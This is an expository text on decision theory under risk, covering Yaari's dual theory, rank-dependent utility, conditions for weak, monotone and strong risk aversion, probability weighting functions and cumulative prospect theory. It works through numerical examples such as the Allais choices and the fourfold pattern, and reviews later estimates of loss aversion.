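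If w(p) = p², the value of a lottery is the mean of the lower of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws exceed some sum is the square of the chance that one does. The $100 coin flip is worth $25, because both draws pay $100 a quarter of the time. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2016) connects averages of this kind to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. For positive payoffs, the value with w(p) = p² is the lottery's mean multiplied by one minus its Gini coefficient.

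In the dual theory, adding $1,000 to every payoff raises the certainty equivalent by $1,000, and doubling every payoff doubles it. These properties make the theory easy to use but have some odd implications. For example, if an investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, the value of the portfolio is linear in the share held in the risky asset. The investor will therefore put everything into one of the two assets, unless they are indifferent between them.

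Linear utility also makes Allais's choices hard to match, because it makes $5 million worth five times as much as $1 million. A person with w(p) = p² chooses A2 and A3. A person with w(p) = p³ values A1 at $1 million, A2 at about $974,000, A3 at $5,000 and A4 at $1,331, and so chooses A1 and A3, but would sell a 10% chance of $5 million for $5,000. Rank-dependent utility with a curved u can match the choices with much less pessimism.

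### Independence among acts that rank the states alike

Yaari's central axiom mixes payoffs, whereas the independence axiom of expected utility mixes probabilities. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $30 on heads and $10 on tails, and another pays $10 on heads and $30 on tails. Both induce the same lottery, so a probabilistically sophisticated person finds them equally good. Averaging their payoffs state by state gives $20 for certain, which most people prefer to either bet. The average is a hedge because each bet pays more when the other pays less. An independence axiom that covered payoff mixtures of all acts would rule out this preference.

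Yaari therefore requires independence only among comonotonic acts, which are acts that rank the states alike. If one of these acts pays more on heads than on tails, none of the others may pay less on heads than on tails. For example, a bet that pays $18 on heads and $14 on tails is comonotonic with the bet that pays $30 on heads and $10 on tails. Someone with linear utility and w(p) = p² values both at $15. The average of the two pays $24 on heads and $12 on tails, and is also worth $15, because averaging provides no hedge when both bets pay more on heads.

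The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the axiom for lotteries. If L is at least as good as M, it must remain so after we average each with any third lottery N, percentile by percentile and in the same proportion. This averages the highest payoffs with the highest and the lowest with the lowest, so no hedging can occur.

With curved utility, the axioms of expected utility are restricted to acts that rank the states alike. Among such acts, each state has the same decision weight in every act, so rank-dependent utility orders them as expected utility would if the decision weights were the probabilities. Conversely, Diecidue and Wakker note that if outcomes vary continuously and expected utility holds within every set of acts that rank the states alike, a formula with rank-dependent weights on events represents the person's preferences over all acts. This formula is Choquet expected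 utility, which David Schmeidler published in 1989 for choices without known probabilities. If the person is also probabilistically sophisticated, the weights depend only on the events' probabilities, and the formula becomes rank-dependent utility. Quiggin's own axioms left some mathematical questions open, and *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) settled them with a minor modification.

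With this restriction, the sure-thing principle applies to Allais's lottery tickets only if changing the shared payoff on tickets 1 to 89 does not change the order of the tickets from worst to best under each act. Ticket 100 is worse than tickets 1 to 89 under A2 but better than them under A4, so the principle no longer links the choice between A1 and A2 to the choice between A3 and A4.

Rank-dependent utility still links some other choices. Suppose both options pay $5 million on tickets 1 to 89 in one version of the problem and $10 million in another, and no other ticket pays more in either version. A person must then choose the same way in both versions.

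We can also state what Allais's choices require of w. If the utilities are 0, 1 and h, a person chooses A1 and A3 when

1 − w(0.99) > (h − 1)w(0.10) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

Some h satisfies both inequalities if w rises more between 99% and certainty than between 10% and 11%. Every strictly convex w does.

### When people dislike every spread

Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, proved that, for differentiable u and w, a person dislikes mean-preserving spreads if and only if u is concave and w is convex.

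A single spread shows why. Suppose a lottery can pay m + d, m or m − d, among other sums, but nothing in between. Let q be the chance of getting m + d or better, and r the chance of getting m or better. Now take a probability of 2e from m, and move half of it up to m + d and half down to m − d. The change in value is

[w(q + e) − w(q)] × [u(m + d) − u(m)] − [w(r) − w(r − e)] × [u(m) − u(m − d)].

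Since r is larger than q, a convex w makes the rise in w no larger in the first product than in the second. A concave u does the same for the rise in utility, so the person dislikes the spread.

The converse uses two special cases. If d is very small, the two rises in utility are almost equal, so the person can dislike all such spreads only if w is convex. If r and q are very close, the two rises in w are almost equal, so u must be concave. Hence a person with a convex stretch of u or a concave stretch of w will not dislike all such spreads, whatever the shape of the other function.

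A convex w is pessimistic because an outcome of given probability gets more weight the worse its rank. The same property affects the indifference curves in the probability triangle, whose slope is

[w′(1 − p_1) / w′(p_3)] × (u_2 − u_1) / (u_3 − u_2),

where w′ is the slope of w. If w is convex, the fraction in w′ is at least one, so the curves are at least as steep as under expected utility. They get steeper as the chance of the worst outcome falls and flatter as the chance of the best outcome rises. Convexity therefore does not produce fanning out throughout the triangle.

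### Weak risk aversion needs less

Weak and strong risk aversion, which are equivalent under expected utility, separate in the rank-dependent model.

If u is concave, weak risk aversion requires only that w(p) is never above p. Lowering the weights on the steps up from the worst outcome can only reduce a lottery's value, so V is at most the expected utility, which is at most the utility of the mean. But w can stay below p without being convex. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, compare two lotteries, each with four equally likely payoffs:

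| | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Y | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Y is a mean-preserving spread of X. Suppose utility equals money, and w is 0.10 at 25%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.50 at 75%. The person then values X at $1,200 and Y at $1,500. Both values are well below the mean of $2,000, but the person prefers Y, the riskier lottery, because it raises the chance of getting more than $2,000 from 25% to 50%, where this w rises steeply.

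Weak risk aversion also requires that w(p) never exceed p, whatever the shape of a smooth u. Suppose someone has a sure sum and gets a chance p of a small bonus. Utility is almost a straight line over a small enough range, so the chance is worth about w(p) times the bonus. If w(p) exceeds p, the person prefers the chance to getting its mean for certain, which violates weak risk aversion.

A person can, however, be weakly risk averse without a concave u. Chateauneuf and colleagues mention a person with u(x) = x² and w(p) = p², for payoffs of zero or more. A chance p of winning x, and nothing otherwise, has utility p²x², which is exactly the utility of its mean, px. No other lottery has a higher utility than its mean does. The person is therefore weakly risk averse, even though each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before. But they prefer some lotteries to less risky ones with the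 same mean. Their certainty equivalent is $50.74 for a coin flip between $100 and $10, and $55 for a riskier flip between $110 and nothing, which has the same mean.

Conversely, someone with diminishing marginal utility can seek risk if w is optimistic enough. Allais had objected that expected utility uses one function to represent both satisfaction from money and attitude to risk. Wakker values rank-dependent utility because it separates the two, so that economists could use the same utility function for choices under risk and for judgements about welfare or taxation.

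### Stretching a lottery

Quiggin proposed monotone risk aversion, which lies between the weak and strong kinds and concerns spreads that stretch the whole lottery. Such a spread adds a risk with a mean of zero that never pays less when the original lottery pays more, so the gap between any two percentiles stays the same or widens. Going from the flip between $100 and $10 to the one between $110 and nothing is a stretch, but going from X to Y in the table above is not, because the gap between the two best payoffs narrows from $2,000 to $1,000.

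Chateauneuf and colleagues give taxation as an example of the opposite change. If both tax and net income rise with gross income, a tax that returns its average revenue to everyone reduces risk in this sense.

Their main theorem compares two numbers. The index of greediness is the largest factor by which marginal utility can rise as a person gets richer. It is 1 if u is concave and higher otherwise. The index of pessimism is the smallest value, over all p between 0 and 1, of

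[(1 − w(p)) / w(p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p].

The index of pessimism is the factor by which w inflates the odds against winning. A person is monotonely risk averse if and only if their index of pessimism is at least as high as their index of greediness. For w(p) = p², the index of pessimism is 2, so this person is monotonely risk averse if the slope of their utility function never more than doubles. But the slope of x² grows without limit, so the person with u(x) = x² likes some stretches.

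Gul's weighting formula for two outcomes, p / [1 + β(1 − p)], multiplies the odds against winning by 1 + β at every p. When β is positive, the index of pessimism is therefore 1 + β.

| Attitude | What the person never prefers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong risk aversion | A mean-preserving spread | u concave and w convex |
| Monotone risk aversion | A stretched lottery | Pessimism at least as high as greediness |
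| Weak risk aversion | A lottery to its mean | w(p) never above p; this suffices if u is concave |

Monotone and weak risk aversion coincide when u is concave. Wang and Wu (2025) report in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* that no complete condition for weak risk aversion is yet known when u is not concave.

### Comparing two people

The theorem on strong risk aversion has a comparative version. Chew and colleagues show that Ann is more risk averse than Bob if and only if her utility function is a concave transformation of his and her w is a convex transformation of his. If Ann's utility is more concave than Bob's but she is less pessimistic, neither is more risk averse than the other by this standard.

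Eeckhoudt and Laeven measure how much each part contributes. Start with a lottery that pays d above a person's wealth with probability s, and d below it otherwise. Take a small probability e from each outcome and move it to a middle outcome. The person is indifferent to this change if the middle outcome is below their wealth by about

(d²/2) × (−u″/u′) + (de/2) × (w″/w′),

where the derivatives of u are at the person's wealth and those of w are at s. The first term depends on the curvature of utility and the second on the curvature of w. For someone with linear utility and w(p) = p², let s be 50%, d $10 and e five percentage points. The premium is 50 cents, and it comes entirely from w.

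Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021), in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability*, measure the same aversion in units of probability. Their measure is the increase in the chance of the better outcome that would make the original lottery as good as the less risky lottery with a middle outcome equal to the person's wealth. In this example, the increase is about a quarter of a percentage point.

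Mean-preserving spreads are undefined for outcomes without a numerical scale, such as states of health. Baccelli and colleagues therefore define a spread as a change that makes bad outcomes worse and good outcomes better, relative to some cut-off. They call Ann strongly more risk averse than Bob if he accepts every spread that she accepts, and weakly more risk averse if this holds for spreads of sure outcomes. The same condition characterises both relations under expected utility, but not under rank-dependent utility.

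### Prudence

Economists use prudence to explain why people save more when their future income becomes riskier. A prudent person who must bear a zero-mean risk would rather bear it when they are well off than when they are badly off. Under expected utility, a risk-averse person is prudent if their marginal utility falls more and more slowly as wealth rises. Wang and Wu formally define prudence as consistency with third-order stochastic dominance, a standard definition that also implies strong risk aversion.

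They find that prudence leaves almost no room for probability weighting. For any prudent person in the rank-dependent model, w must be a straight line below certainty, w(p) = λp, with at most a jump to 1 at p = 1. The value of a lottery is then

V = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × utility of the worst outcome.

Unless λ is zero, u must also satisfy the condition for prudence under expected utility. The person in our earlier maxmin example has such a w, with λ = 0.99, and chose A1 and A3, so prudence is compatible with Allais's choices. But prudence rules out every smooth w except w(p) = p.

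The proof compares the value of a small bonus at two places in the ranking. Suppose a person gets roughly their current wealth with probability α and something much worse otherwise. In half of the good cases, they also face noise that almost always gives a tiny gain and very rarely a larger loss. The noisy half therefore ranks almost entirely above the quiet half. A prudent person prefers a tiny bonus in the noisy half, because the noise then falls on the better outcome. Apart from a common factor, the bonus is worth w(α/2) in the noisy half and w(α) − w(α/2) in the quiet half, so prudence requires w(α/2) ≥ w(α) − w(α/2). But strong risk aversion makes w convex, which implies the opposite inequality. The two amounts are therefore equal for every α below 1, so w is linear for probabilities below 1.

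The result extends to all higher-order attitudes of this kind. It generalises an earlier theorem by Louis Eeckhoudt, Roger Laeven and Harris Schlesinger, who assumed linear utility and a smooth w and found that only w(p) = p was consistent with prudence. Explaining precautionary saving with a smooth, curved w therefore requires giving up this definition of prudence.

### The inverse-S shape

Most weighting functions that researchers estimate from choices are neither convex nor concave throughout. They rise steeply near zero, flatten in the middle and rise steeply again near certainty. This is the inverse-S shape. Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

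w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

where g = 1 gives w(p) = p, and lower values down to about 0.28 give a more pronounced inverse S. With g = 0.61, their estimate for gains, the function takes these values:

| p | 1% | 10% | 34% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w(p) | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.339 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |

We can now apply the model to Allais's options, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15 as before.

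| Option | Weight on $0 | Weight on $1 million | Weight on $5 million | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.088 | 0.725 | 0.186 | 0.940 |
| A3 | 0.814 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.214 |
| A4 | 0.805 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 |

This person chooses A1 over A2 and A3 over A4. The 1% chance of nothing in A2 gets a weight of almost 9%, which outweighs the 10% chance of the larger prize. The weight on nothing is less than one percentage point higher in A3 than in A4, so the person chooses A3 for its larger prize.

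The person is not risk averse throughout, because w(p) is above p for chances below about 34%. Most people's utility is close to linear over sums of up to $100, so a 1% chance of $100 is worth about $5.53 to this person. Its mean is only $1, so they are not even weakly risk averse. Yet if they have $100 and face a 1% risk of losing it, their position is worth only $91.16 to them, so they would pay up to $8.84 for insurance. Quiggin used this shape of w to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

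Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) point out in *Probability and Risk* that an inverse-S weighting function does not overweight every small probability. With g = 0.61, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 1% chance of the worst gets 8.8%. But a 1% chance of an outcome in the middle, with a 50% chance of something better, gets only 0.5%.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for w, which Fehr-Duda and Epper compare:

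| Formula | w(p) | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Power | p^g, with g > 1 | Convex |
| Gul | p / [1 + β(1 − p)], with β > 0 | Convex |
| Karmarkar | p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g], with g < 1 | Inverse S that crosses the diagonal at 50% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | As above | Inverse S whose crossing point moves with g |
| Prelec, one parameter | exp[−(−ln p)^a], with a < 1 | Inverse S that crosses at about 37% |
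| Goldstein and Einhorn | δp^g / [δp^g + (1 − p)^g], with g < 1 | Karmarkar's formula with a parameter δ for height |
| Prelec, two parameters | exp[−b(−ln p)^a], with a < 1 | Inverse S with a parameter b for convexity |

A power weighting function allows the common consequence effect but not the common ratio effect, because dividing two probabilities by the same number leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The common ratio effect requires subproportionality, which means that the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller falls as both probabilities shrink in proportion. Gul's formula and Prelec's one-parameter formula have this property for all probabilities.

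Tversky and Kahneman's formula lacks this property for very small probabilities, but that often does not matter. In the earlier example, people chose first between a 90% chance of $3,000 and a 45% chance of $6,000, and then between a 0.2% chance of $3,000 and a 0.1% chance of $6,000. With g = 0.61, the ratio of the weights is 1.80 in the first choice and 1.51 in the second. Someone for whom $6,000 has 1.7 times the utility of $3,000 therefore takes the $3,000 option first and the $6,000 option second, as most subjects did.

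A drawback of this formula is that g changes the height of the curve as well as its shape. Lowering g bends the curve more and lowers the point where it crosses the diagonal. A lower curve has much the same effect on choices as a more concave utility function, so it can be hard to estimate g and utility curvature separately. Fehr-Duda and Epper recommend two-parameter formulas for individuals, whose weighting functions vary a great deal.

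### Attitude or misperception

The model does not require w(p) to be a person's mistaken belief about the probability of an outcome, because the person's choices between bets reveal the probabilities p separately from w. The pessimist with $30, $20 and $10 can know that the three chances are equal and still weight them differently. A mistake about the probability of one third would not explain why the weight on $10 falls when another prize drops below it.

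The weights can also be deliberate. Diecidue and Wakker argue that a person may decide that bad outcomes matter more than equally likely good ones. They cite the psychologist Lola Lopes, who compared judgements about risk with judgements about inequality. Someone comparing societies can give extra weight to the poor without misjudging how many poor people there are. Lopes also asked people to think aloud while choosing between lotteries, and found that they paid much attention to the chance of getting at least a certain sum, which is the kind of probability to which the function w applies.

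But choices among lotteries cannot show that the weights are deliberate. Diecidue and Wakker accept that pessimism may also come from an irrational belief that bad events tend to happen more often. Optimism or pessimism alone also doesn't explain the inverse S, because the same person overweights small chances of both the best and the worst outcomes. Part of the shape seems to reflect limited sensitivity to probability. People react strongly when an impossible outcome becomes possible or a likely one becomes certain, but too little to changes in between. Fehr-Duda and Epper therefore distinguish the curvature of w, which measures the departure from linear weighting, from its height, which they interpret as optimism.

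## Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point, which is often what the person has now. Unlike rank-dependent utility, it therefore takes into account whether the person sees an outcome as a gain or a loss.

### The formula

Let x be the change from the reference point, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The value function is

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses.

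The exponent a is usually below 1, which means that people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. Raising a gain from $10 to $20 adds more value than raising it from $110 to $120, and increasing a loss from $10 to $20 removes more value than increasing it from $110 to $120. The function is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses. Loss aversion is measured by λ (lambda), which is usually assumed to be above 1. Losing $100 lowers value λ times as much as gaining $100 raises it. Tversky and Kahneman used power functions because their subjects' certainty equivalents grew roughly in proportion to the stakes, and within the theory only power functions have this property.

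There are two weighting functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. Gains get their decision weights as in rank-dependent utility, with w⁺ as the weighting function. For losses the theory starts from the other end, so the weight of a loss is

w⁻(chance of that loss or worse) − w⁻(chance of a worse loss).

The value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its gains and losses, each multiplied by its weight. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p). The 1979 version of prospect theory used the same weighting function for gains and losses.

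Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. You win the number of dollars you roll if it is even, and pay that number if it is odd. We can work out the value with their median estimates, which are an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25, and, in their one-parameter weighting formula, a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Decision weight | Weight × value |
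|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 4.84 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 1.155 |
| +$4 | 3.39 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.329 |
| +$2 | 1.84 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 0.156 |
| −$1 | −2.25 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −0.235 |
| −$3 | −5.92 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −0.702 |
| −$5 | −9.27 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −2.140 |

The total is −1.437, which is the value of losing 60 cents. The game has a mean gain of 50 cents, but this person would pay up to 60 cents to avoid playing it.

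The weights on the gains add up to 0.42 and those on the losses to 0.45, for a total of 0.87. The weights always sum to 1 in a lottery with only gains or only losses, but in a mixed lottery the sum can be smaller or larger because gains and losses use different weighting functions. Since the reference point has a value of zero, the missing 0.13 has the same effect as an extra chance of no change. The theory still respects dominance. Moving probability from a loss to a gain reduces the total weight on losses and increases the total weight on gains, and both changes raise the lottery's value.

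### What the axioms require

The axioms compare steps in utility. Suppose that raising a payoff from $10 to $20 in one state does not make up for a given reduction in payoffs in the other states, but raising it from $30 to $45 does. The second step must then add more utility than the first. Expected utility requires that no other set of choices reverse this ranking. Rank-dependent utility requires this consistency only among acts that rank the states in the same order. Cumulative prospect theory further limits the requirement to cases where the four payoffs are all gains or all losses.

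The second condition, which Tversky and Kahneman call double matching, connects gains and losses. If a person is indifferent between two acts when all the losses are replaced with zero, and also when all the gains are replaced with zero instead, they must be indifferent between the original acts. Together with continuity, dominance and a ranking without cycles, the two conditions are equivalent to the theory when there are at least three states.

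### The 1992 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions and received $25. A computer showed them a lottery, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with its mean and seven sure sums. They chose between the lottery and each sum, then did the same with seven more closely spaced sums. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sum they accepted and the highest they rejected. There were 56 lotteries of this kind, half with gains and half with losses, and each had two outcomes of at most $400.

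Eight more problems concerned loss aversion. In four of them, subjects said how large a gain would make them accept a coin flip that could also lose them a given sum. The median answers were $61 for a possible loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, so the gain had to be about twice the loss.

The other four problems tested whether the reference point matters. In one, subjects compared a coin flip between winning $50 and losing $20 with a flip between winning x and losing $50. The median x that made the two equally good was $112. Another problem added $70 to the fixed payoffs, so subjects compared a flip between $120 and $50 with a flip between x and $20. If adding $70 to every payoff made no difference, the median x would have been $182, but it was $149. When no loss was possible, subjects needed only $29 more in the better outcome to accept $30 less in the worse one,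 instead of $62. A utility function that curves smoothly over wealth cannot produce so large a difference when wealth changes by only $70.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the theory to each subject separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median weighting parameters were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These parameters give a w⁺(50%) of 0.42 and a w⁻(50%) of 0.45. Both weights were below one half for all 25 subjects. Under rank-dependent utility, if one is below one half, the other must be above it.

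The students' pay did not depend on their choices. Tversky and Kahneman reply that several studies had found little difference between paid and unpaid subjects. They also cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at these stakes, subjects on average priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. The experiment asked for selling prices, which tend to exceed certainty equivalents derived from choices, so it is better evidence that people overweight small chances than of how much they overweight them.

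A more basic limitation is that the 56 main lotteries each had only two outcomes. *Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries*, a 2025 working paper, shows that a betweenness model can produce almost the same weights for such lotteries, and finds that it fits the 1992 data even better once the mixed lotteries are included. The paper concludes that the experiment contains no evidence for probability weighting. A safer conclusion is that the data show how people respond to probabilities in two-outcome lotteries, but not whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank among several. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger later disputed that it does.

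### The fourfold pattern

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people are risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. The table below compares the subjects' median certainty equivalents with those we calculate from the median parameter estimates.

| Lottery | Mean | Median subject | From the estimates | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
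| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk seeking |

To derive the pattern, consider a chance p of winning x. Its value is w⁺(p)x^a, while the value of its mean is (px)^a. The person prefers the lottery if

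w⁺(p) > p^a.

With the median estimates, this holds for chances below about 24%. For losses, the choice is between a chance p of losing x and a sure loss of px. Both have negative values, so λ multiplies both and cancels out. The person prefers the lottery if w⁻(p) < p^a, which holds when p is above almost the same threshold.

The inverse-S weighting functions overweight small probabilities, which makes unlikely gains attractive and unlikely losses frightening, and underweight large ones, which has the opposite effect. The curvature of the value function favours caution with gains and risk taking with losses at every probability. It therefore reinforces the effect of the weighting when p is large and opposes it when p is small, which is why the switch for gains comes at 24% rather than at 34%, where w⁺(p) equals p.

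When the chance of the non-zero outcome was 10% or less, subjects were risk seeking in 78% of their choices about gains and risk averse in 80% of their choices about losses. When it was 50% or more, they were risk averse in 88% of their choices about gains and risk seeking in 87% of their choices about losses. Twenty-two of the 25 subjects showed all four parts of this pattern. But there was no general trait of risk aversion, since a subject's caution about likely gains barely predicted their caution about unlikely losses.

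### Three sources of risk attitude

In a mixed lottery, loss aversion joins curvature and weighting. Suppose a coin flip can lose someone $100. A person with linear value, no loss aversion and no weighting would accept it if it could also win them $100. We can add the three sources one at a time, using the median estimates:

| Sources included | Gain needed to offset a 50% chance of losing $100 |
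|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| Loss aversion | $225 |
| Loss aversion and curvature | $251 |
| Loss aversion, curvature and weighting | $274 |

Loss aversion accounts for most of the increase. Curvature adds to it because value grows less than proportionally with the amount, so the gain must be more than 2.25 times the loss to have 2.25 times the value. Weighting adds the rest because w⁻(50%) is slightly higher than w⁺(50%). The result is well above the $202 that the median subject asked for, so the median estimates fit the mixed problems less well than they fit the other problems.

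Schmidt and Zank (2005), in *What is Loss Aversion?*, define loss aversion by what people choose. They find that in cumulative prospect theory both the weighting functions and utility contribute to it, so it is not the same thing as λ. In the 1979 theory, utility captures all of it.

Definitions of loss aversion based only on the value function also differ. Kahneman and Tversky's original condition is that people reject every 50-50 bet to win or lose the same sum. William Neilson proposed a stronger condition, that the value per dollar of any gain never exceeds the value per dollar of any loss. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) presents both conditions. The 1992 value function meets the first but not the second. Without probability weighting, a person with this value function would accept a fair bet with 1,000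 chances in 1,001 of winning $1 and one chance of losing $1,000. Sensitivity to losses diminishes away from the reference point, so the loss has only 982 times the value of the gain.

Schmidt and Zank showed in *Risk Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2008) that someone in this theory is strongly risk averse only if w⁺ is convex and w⁻ is concave. If the weighting functions are continuous, utility must also be concave throughout, including over losses. A concave w⁻ is pessimistic, as a convex w⁺ is, because w⁻ applies to the chance of a given loss or worse. The conditions on curvature are thus those for rank-dependent utility, stated separately for gains and losses.

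Spreads that start at the reference point also involve loss aversion. Suppose we move half of a small probability of no change to a gain of d and the other half to a loss of d. A person dislikes this only if λ times the increase in w⁻ is at least as large as the increase in w⁺. The theory's usual assumptions rule out strong risk aversion however large λ is, because the value function is convex for losses and neither weighting function has the required shape over its whole range.

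### Where the estimates stand now

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 students, but later research found an average close to it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles dated 1992 to 2017. The mean was 1.955, and the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10 with a probability of 95%.

Most such studies used students, who differ from the general public. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in all and real money at stake. They offered 1,000 of these people a coin flip that would win $10 or lose $12. The median estimates from 1992 imply that a person would need a possible win of about $33 to risk losing $12, yet 60% accepted. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh did. Economists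 asked to predict these results expected 31% of the students and 30% of the public to accept.

Chapman and colleagues then chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, which let them separate λ from the curvature of utility. About half of the public had a λ below 1, compared with 16% to 32% of the student samples. The public was not keener on gambling in general, since only 39% preferred a coin flip between $15 and nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students. People with a λ below 1 also reported more gambling and held more of their assets in stocks, which suggests that the measure captures more than careless answers. These results support the idea that people treat gains and losses differently, but many people give more weight to gains than to losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

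The choice of gambles matters too. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found that they could make estimated loss aversion disappear, or even reverse, by changing the range of gains and losses people saw. Critics objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different sets of choices. In their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains and Losses Experienced*, Walasek and Stewart maintain that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. The size of the stakes may also matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that in 2022 Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion for small sums when they used the original method. But they found none in five further studies, with 2,001 participants, that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. So a λ of about 2 fairly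 summarizes the published experiments, but it is a poor guess for a member of the public deciding about a few dollars.

For the other parameters, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. The average exponents were about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the value function is more curved than the 1992 estimates implied. They used Goldstein and Einhorn's formula as a common scale for the weighting function. The average g was 0.68, which gives a clear inverse S, and the average δ was 0.98, which means almost no general optimism or pessimism.

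With these averages, a 50% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.42. Yet the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $100 and nothing hardly changes, from $37 with the 1992 estimates to $35 with the averages. The median subject in 1992 said $36. With the averages, this caution comes mostly from utility rather than mostly from weighting, as it did with the 1992 estimates.

With the averages, a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $4, less than its mean of $5, so the person is no longer risk seeking for unlikely gains. This is a reason not to treat the averages as describing a typical person, since they combine studies that used different formulas and methods. Imai and colleagues find that the method is the best single predictor of the estimates. Studies that ask people to choose between a lottery and a list of sure sums, much as Tversky and Kahneman did, find exponents about 0.25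 higher and a stronger inverse S than studies with single choices between two options. The differences between studies that Imai and colleagues could record explain only about a fifth of the variation in g, but they still put the probability that a new study will find an inverse S at over 99%.

### The Allais choices with the median estimates

Cumulative prospect theory can accommodate the Allais choices, but its best-known parameters do not produce them. If the reference point is the person's current wealth, Allais's options contain no losses, so only w⁺ and the exponent matter. If the value of $1 million is set to 1, the value of $5 million is 5^0.88, or about 4.12.

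| Option | Weight on $1 million | Weight on $5 million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.725 | 0.186 | 1.49 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.77 |
| A4 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.20 |

This person chooses A2 and A3, like an expected utility maximiser who is only mildly risk averse. The extra weight on the 1% chance of nothing does not offset a prize worth four times as much as the sure million.

To choose both A1 and A3 with this w⁺, the person must value $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. Our earlier example worked because its utility of 1.15 is in this range. With a power function, the exponent would have to be below 0.24. The averages of Imai and colleagues do not produce both choices, because they put the ratio at 2.94, and with their weighting function it would have to be between 1.06 and 1.24.

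Perhaps someone who is offered a sure million comes to see it as theirs, so that winning nothing feels like losing it. With $1 million as the reference point, A1 is worth 0. A2 offers a 10% chance of gaining $4 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so its value is 0.63 − 0.09 = 0.54. The person still chooses A2 because, even with loss aversion, the 1% chance of a loss counts for less than the 10% chance of a gain four times as large.

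The estimates also narrowly fail to predict the common ratio effect in the earlier example. The value of $6,000 is 1.84 times that of $3,000, while the weight on a 90% chance is 1.80 times the weight on a 45% chance. The person therefore takes the 45% chance of $6,000 in the first choice, unlike most subjects. An exponent of 0.80 would fit the majority's answers to both choices. The problem with Allais's millions is much larger and comes from the value function. Tversky and Kahneman estimated its exponent from sums of up to a few hundred dollars, and there is little reason to expect the same exponent to hold for sums ten thousand times as large.

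### Is it probabilistically sophisticated?

Cumulative prospect theory is probabilistically sophisticated if the probabilities are given and the reference point is fixed. The value of an option then depends only on the probabilities of its gains and losses, and the theory respects dominance. The value function can have a kink at the reference point because probabilistic sophistication does not require V to be smooth.

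Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into two phases, and the formula covers only the second. In the first, the person frames the problem, which includes deciding what counts as a gain or a loss. The wording of the problem can affect how the person frames it, and Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory of framing exists.

Their own data show that a choice can depend on whether outcomes are described as gains and losses or as totals. Suppose we give someone $70 and offer them a choice between two coin flips, and their preferences match the median subject's. The first flip wins $50 or loses $20, and the second wins $90 or loses $50. If they regard the $70 as already theirs, they choose the first, because the second would need a prize of $112 to be as attractive. If we instead describe the same flips by their totals, the first pays $120 or $50, and the second pays $160 or $20. They now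 choose the second, because a prize of $149 would have been enough to match the first. The lotteries over final sums are identical in the two descriptions, so no function V of those lotteries can produce both choices.

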